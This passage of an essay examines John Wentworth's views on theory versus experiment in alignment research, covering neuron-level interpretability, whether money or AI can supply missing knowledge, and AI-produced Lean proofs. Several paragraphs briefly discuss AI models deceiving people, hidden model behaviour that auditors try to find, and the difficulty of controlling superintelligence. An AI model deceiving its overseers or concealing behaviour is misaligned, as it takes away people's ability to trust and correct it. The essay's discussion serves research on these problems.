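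Iteration has also worked where researchers already have good measures. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes reducing ten known failures, with reductions that carried over to new tests. But the paper distinguishes these failures from problems where people struggle to judge success.

The audits are proxies too, so better results on them do not show how far an improvement extends. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier success, because some kinds of training can carry over even if most don't. But it suggests that researchers still lack a theory for predicting which kinds will.

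Lindsey's team responded by moving away from trying to explain networks completely and towards work that could improve safety within 18 months, along with basic research on how models generalise, rather than by turning to theory. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier and explained it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both teams had spent years trying to understand networks from the inside, so their decisions are some evidence that experiments are now more productive, though other teams may have different skills and less urgent problems.

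### One job per neuron

Research on neurons, the small computing units of a network, tests Wentworth's 2023 claims more specifically. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), estimates that about 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

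Many researchers had thought neurons looked messy because of superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses each one to represent several unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks they misread the evidence. In one older image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the design, at least 99% were. Other neurons only seem to mix unrelated things. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself".

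*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. One neuron, for instance, adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Its role looks muddled if you study only the texts that activate it, but its output is simple.

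These findings support Wentworth's claim that polysemanticity is avoidable, and his broader expectation that networks contain structure people can understand. They weaken his claim that neurons are the wrong unit, though he could reply that researchers have now discovered the network's units, as he said they must, and that these happen to be neurons. Researchers made this discovery with better tools and close observation, without the theory of abstraction that he considered the bottleneck.

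The estimates may not hold everywhere, and Cammarata notes that they depend on the chosen thresholds. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that a model needs only a few of its neurons at a time. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) replied that their figures came from a single model, and tested 23 models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks how far the findings depend on the texts tested. Wentworth would ask this too, since he cares more about whether an approximation holds everywhere than about how exact it is.

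Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers do, but can steer a model about as well as trained methods and help auditors find hidden behaviour. Using single neurons to explain what the whole network is doing is harder. Jonas and Kording had a complete map of their chip's transistors and still couldn't explain how it computed. Neurons are more informative than transistors because many correspond to recognisable concepts, but researchers still have to work out how thousands of them combine to produce a plan or a lie. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, argues that the field still needs a clearer account of what the parts of a network's computation are.

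### Five years later

In 2021 Wentworth thought his whole plan had a better than even chance of working in time. He expected to have a workable paradigm, meaning a general roadmap and set of tools, within about five years. He also hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022. Engineers could then apply them to neural networks.

*The Plan − 2025 Update* describes much slower progress. Wentworth says that natural latents are arguably the only rigorous foothold on the central problem so far. They help show which information a high-level description should include, but not what laws connect the pieces or how a network comes to represent them. He and his collaborator David Lorell were looking for the next foothold and did not yet know what it would be. In 2024 they had estimated that they would need to be three or four times as productive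 to feel roughly on track. The algorithms were clearly not ready by the expected date, and the five years are almost over without the paradigm he predicted.

This weakens Wentworth's advice to spend as much time as possible on fundamental understanding, though theory can still be the taut constraint, since an input may be scarce because it is hard to produce. A shadow price measures the gain from one more unit of theory, but not the work needed to produce it. If a good model is worth ten experiments but takes as long as twenty, a researcher will achieve more by running the experiments.

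## Can money or AI supply the missing theory?

*Theory and Data as Constraints* ends by arguing that money can't reliably buy missing theory, because a buyer must already have some ability to recognise good theory. The commanders in the Wald legend thought it obvious that the armour should go where the holes were, so they had no reason to think they needed an expert. Consulting Wald happened to be cheap. Where advice is expensive, Wentworth expects people to seek it only when the need is obvious, and to be caught out repeatedly by things they didn't know they were missing.

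### The king and the dairy farmer

Wentworth had discussed this problem three weeks earlier in *What Money Cannot Buy*, and he returned to it later in 2020 in *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*. His main example is from 1774, when Louis XV of France died of smallpox and an English dairy farmer, Benjamin Jesty, protected his wife and children from it by giving them cowpox, a milder disease. The king could have paid for the same protection, but thousands of healers claimed to offer some, and Wentworth argues that the king couldn't tell which of them was right.

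Wentworth's argument begins with production constraints. Chemists make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, and 6 grams of hydrogen will yield at most 34 grams of ammonia, however much nitrogen they add. For a very rich person, money is like the nitrogen. It is abundant, so the bottleneck is something money can't buy. Wentworth argues that knowledge is often one of those things, because people who lack it can't distinguish those who have it from those who only claim to. There may be a way to cure cancer in five years for a billion dollars, and somebody may know it, but Jeff Bezos couldn't pick that person from the thousands who say they know. Wentworth concludes that we have to understand things ourselves.

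The argument depends mostly on the premise about recognising experts, which some invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose that one in every 100 people who claim to know a cure does, and that the buyer can expose 90% of the rest by questioning them. Out of 100 claimants, the expert and about ten non-experts pass, so the buyer has a 9% chance of choosing correctly. Interviewing 10,000 claimants wouldn't improve those odds, but a buyer who knew enough to expose 99% of the non-experts would have about a 50% chance.

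Money does help if the buyer can see results. A rich buyer could pay all eleven candidates to treat patients and keep the one whose patients recover.

Smallpox was closer to this case than Wentworth's story suggests. Doctors could already inoculate people by deliberately infecting them with smallpox in the hope of a mild case. *Fire with Fire* describes how the Duke of Orleans brought Théodore Tronchin from Geneva in 1756 to inoculate his son and daughter. When asked for permission, Louis XV neither approved nor forbade it. According to Hektoen International (2021), the Paris Faculty of Medicine argued long and bitterly over inoculation before deciding in 1768 to more or less tolerate it. Catherine of Russia was inoculated that October, after Voltaire urged her to do it.

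So a form of protection was on sale in Paris 18 years before the king died, and people who weren't doctors chose it. They could compare deaths among the inoculated with deaths from ordinary smallpox, so they didn't need a theory of immunity. The doctors' quarrel must have made the choice harder, as Wentworth would expect. Cowpox protection would have been harder to buy, because even a king who had heard of Jesty would have had only one family's results to go on. He would have needed a trial, which he could have paid for.

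### How rich is rich enough?

A reviewer of *When Money Is Abundant* found two claims in it. The strong one, stated in the title, is that above some level of wealth and power, knowledge is the most common bottleneck or the only one. The weak one is that things money can't buy can become the bottleneck. The ammonia example supports only the weak claim.

Wentworth's case for the strong claim is mostly personal experience. He thinks knowledge becomes the limiting factor at an annual income in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. With that much, he says, he could probably arrange the experiments needed to discover a cure for cancer if he knew exactly which ones to do. But this threshold applies to someone who already has the theory, so it leaves out most of the expense. Researchers learn which experiments to do partly by doing other experiments, many of which lead nowhere.

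Another reviewer first thought the post trivial, since almost anything is a bottleneck somewhere, but then used its slogan about a dozen times in decisions about a career and a research group's strategy. The reviewer found that in work on AI risk, a new consideration often changed a plan's estimated value by a factor of ten or more, or turned the plan from good to bad. That is some evidence for the strong claim in one field. The reviewer also took seriously the opposite advice, which is to build up money and influence now because research is producing little knowledge and events may later make the right course clear.

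A third reader was willing to spend more on sports shoes to avoid ankle injuries but didn't know which to buy, and had given up on two pairs within a couple of months. A buyer with enough money can try several pairs and find out which are uncomfortable, but one person's experience provides little evidence about which pair prevents a rare injury. As with the rare AI failures that testers miss, the buyer needs either far more observations or a good explanation of why the injury happens.

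### Learning to judge

The 2020 post offers two remedies. One is to conduct broad surveys, which the internet has made easy, such as tracking down most of the physical assets that public companies own. This background knowledge reduces surprises and gives people more ways to check a supposed expert's competence. The other is to practise building gears-level models, because people who have built some are better at recognising a good one.

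Wentworth later described gears-level models as a capital investment. If biologists discover that X affects Z only through Y, they can ignore X when they later study how Y affects Z. By contrast, learning that one random molecule doesn't cure cancer helps very little with the next molecule. Some models are also useful in distant fields. For example, understanding capacitors in electronics helps explain the charged membranes of cells.

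He recommended Judea Pearl's *The Book of Why* and asked readers for other ways to learn the habit, so he had no tested course. The reader with the shoes complained that he didn't say which subjects were worth the effort. This is a gap, because nobody can survey everything, and choosing well requires some of the judgement the survey is meant to develop. Still, a modest improvement in judgement can help a lot. In the invented example, the buyer who exposed 99% of the pretenders was more than five times as likely to find the expert as the one who exposed 90%.

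### When the expert is an AI

Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (March 2023) considers an AI in the role of the expert. He starts from a comic video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains at length that nobody can draw them, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks that people who ask an AI to solve alignment will be in the client's position. Most proposals aim to make the AI a better expert, but he expects the client's ignorance to be the main bottleneck.

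Suppose someone asks GPT-3, an early language model, whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. The model produces the kind of text that would follow such a question on the internet. A researcher examines the network and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so the researcher's boss trusts the answer. Nobody notices that the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. This particular mistake is dated because developers now train models to answer questions, but Wentworth expected the real mistakes to be subtler.

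A better interface might prevent some of these mistakes. Wentworth recalls a plane, possibly the B-52, whose pilots kept retracting the landing gear by accident because its lever was next to an identical one for the flaps. A small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever solved the problem. But somebody had to know which mistake the pilots were making, and an interface for alignment research would need a designer who understood alignment. Wentworth therefore advises people who hope AI will solve alignment to study it themselves, especially the parts that concern AI much smarter than humans. He expects even incomplete understanding to help.

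A reviewer objected that checking an idea is easier than coming up with it. Otherwise, someone who solved alignment could never convince anyone else, and good ideas would have no advantage over bad ones. Employers rely on this whenever they pay for work they couldn't do themselves. Developers could also train an AI to explain its answers clearly. But the reviewer warned that people who know little about alignment can't test whether this training carries over to alignment questions, and that a reckless company might ask its AI for advice and then follow a reckless plan. The reviewer had some hope for developers who move one step at a time with strong safeguards against deception, but said nobody yet knows how to build those safeguards.

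In December 2024 Wentworth's best guess was that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were less important than their admirers thought. In that case, he thought interest in AI would probably slump within a year or so, and AI able to improve itself across many areas was perhaps ten years away. If he was wrong about these models, it might be two or three years away. He thought success would then probably require people to outsource a lot of alignment research to AI, and the main bottleneck would probably be their own understanding of how to align AI much smarter than themselves.

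The slump didn't come, and the alternative he thought less likely now looks more accurate. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano gives no single current approach a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. Christiano says the hope is that AIs will work out the solution themselves.

### Cheap proofs

AI can already supply one kind of theory cheaply. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI used a forthcoming model to solve ten mathematical problems for under $2,000 each. Nobody had made progress on the main questions in these problems for at least a decade. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

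In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a September 2026 forum discussion, the mathematician who started the thread describes academics alarmed by news that amateurs are asking GPT for career-defining theorems and getting them. Another contributor replied that the big breakthroughs so far have come from strong professionals who ask for important results. If that is right, the client's knowledge matters even when the AI proves the theorem.

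OpenAI's release of its ten results includes versions in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and axioms. A buyer who can't follow a proof can still check it by running the program. Proofs are therefore a kind of theory that money can now buy, even for someone who couldn't recognise a good mathematician, but the buyer has to start with an exact statement of what they want proved.

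A proof checker can't establish that a statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that a half is less than one, and types "1/2 < 1" into Lean. By default, Lean treats these as whole numbers and rounds division down, so 1/2 equals 0, and the program confirms only that 0 is less than 1. By the same rule, it will accept as valid a proof that 1/2 + 1/2 = 0.

The same gap is harder to spot in alignment. Lean could easily confirm Wentworth's bound on how much an AI loses by following a proxy measure that is roughly right for every option, but it couldn't confirm that the measure used for any real AI meets that condition. Soares had a similar complaint about Wentworth's theorem, that a flawless proof may not apply to the real world.

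Wentworth has since compared language models to his smartphone, which he uses almost only for maps and private communication. He approves of narrow uses such as search, numerical code and, sometimes, proofs with the help of Lean. These are mostly jobs where a user can check the result.

### Choosing the question

Alignment researchers often have no exact statement to give the AI. A contributor to *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* described many of the field's mathematical problems as either ill-defined or too hard. For example, some researchers want to reason about what would follow if a logically false statement were true. Ordinary logic has no method for this, so someone must first decide what properties such a method should have. It is hard to make such a problem precise enough to solve without losing its relevance to AI.

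AI can write precise questions too. Another contributor, who had been preparing a survey to interest mathematicians in AI safety, reported that Claude and GPT had generated more than 100 pages of open problems for it. The scarce skill is then judging which of those problems would matter to someone building a real system.

Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, a discussion with the mathematician Daniel Litt, raises a similar doubt about research in general. AI may make it much quicker to find a lemma in a paper, but that won't speed up research much if the bottleneck is having a good idea. In Wentworth's terms, faster searching would loosen a constraint that was already slack. But problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for a decade presumably needed some good ideas, so OpenAI's ten solutions suggest that AI can supply such ideas too, at least when the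 question is already precisely stated.

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, distinguishes designing and running experiments, which he thinks suits current AI best, from conceptual work on what researchers are aiming for. He counts designing measures and benchmarks as conceptual work, and says it is often the hardest part of experimental research. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, disputes the assumption that alignment research will speed up in step with AI's capabilities. Some forecasters have used that assumption to predict that most alignment work will happen within a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

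One reason for optimism is that many other fields also need ways to evaluate AI's work. *Can we safely automate alignment research* expects companies to work hard on evaluation wherever a lack of it delays valuable automation. But it warns that mistakes may matter less in those fields, and that solutions may arrive too late if AI advances very quickly.

### Who understands the results?

Even a relevant theorem may be of limited use if nobody understands it, and some mathematicians think understanding is the purpose of mathematics. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls human understanding the product of mathematical work, and theorems and proofs its residue. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Akshay Venkatesh worries that mathematicians will lose direct experience of understanding. For alignment, how much this loss matters depends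 on what people fail to understand. An engineer can safely use a theorem without following its proof, but has to understand its assumptions to know whether it applies to a particular system.

In the same article, Terence Tao looks forward to solving thousands of problems at once and studying them statistically. Theorems would then become a kind of data, and mathematicians would need theory to make sense of them, much as biologists need it for their many measurements.

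AI could also help by teaching the client. The mathematician Pixton (2026) thinks some uses of language models began this year to improve his understanding of mathematics on balance, though he says the effect is still relatively small.
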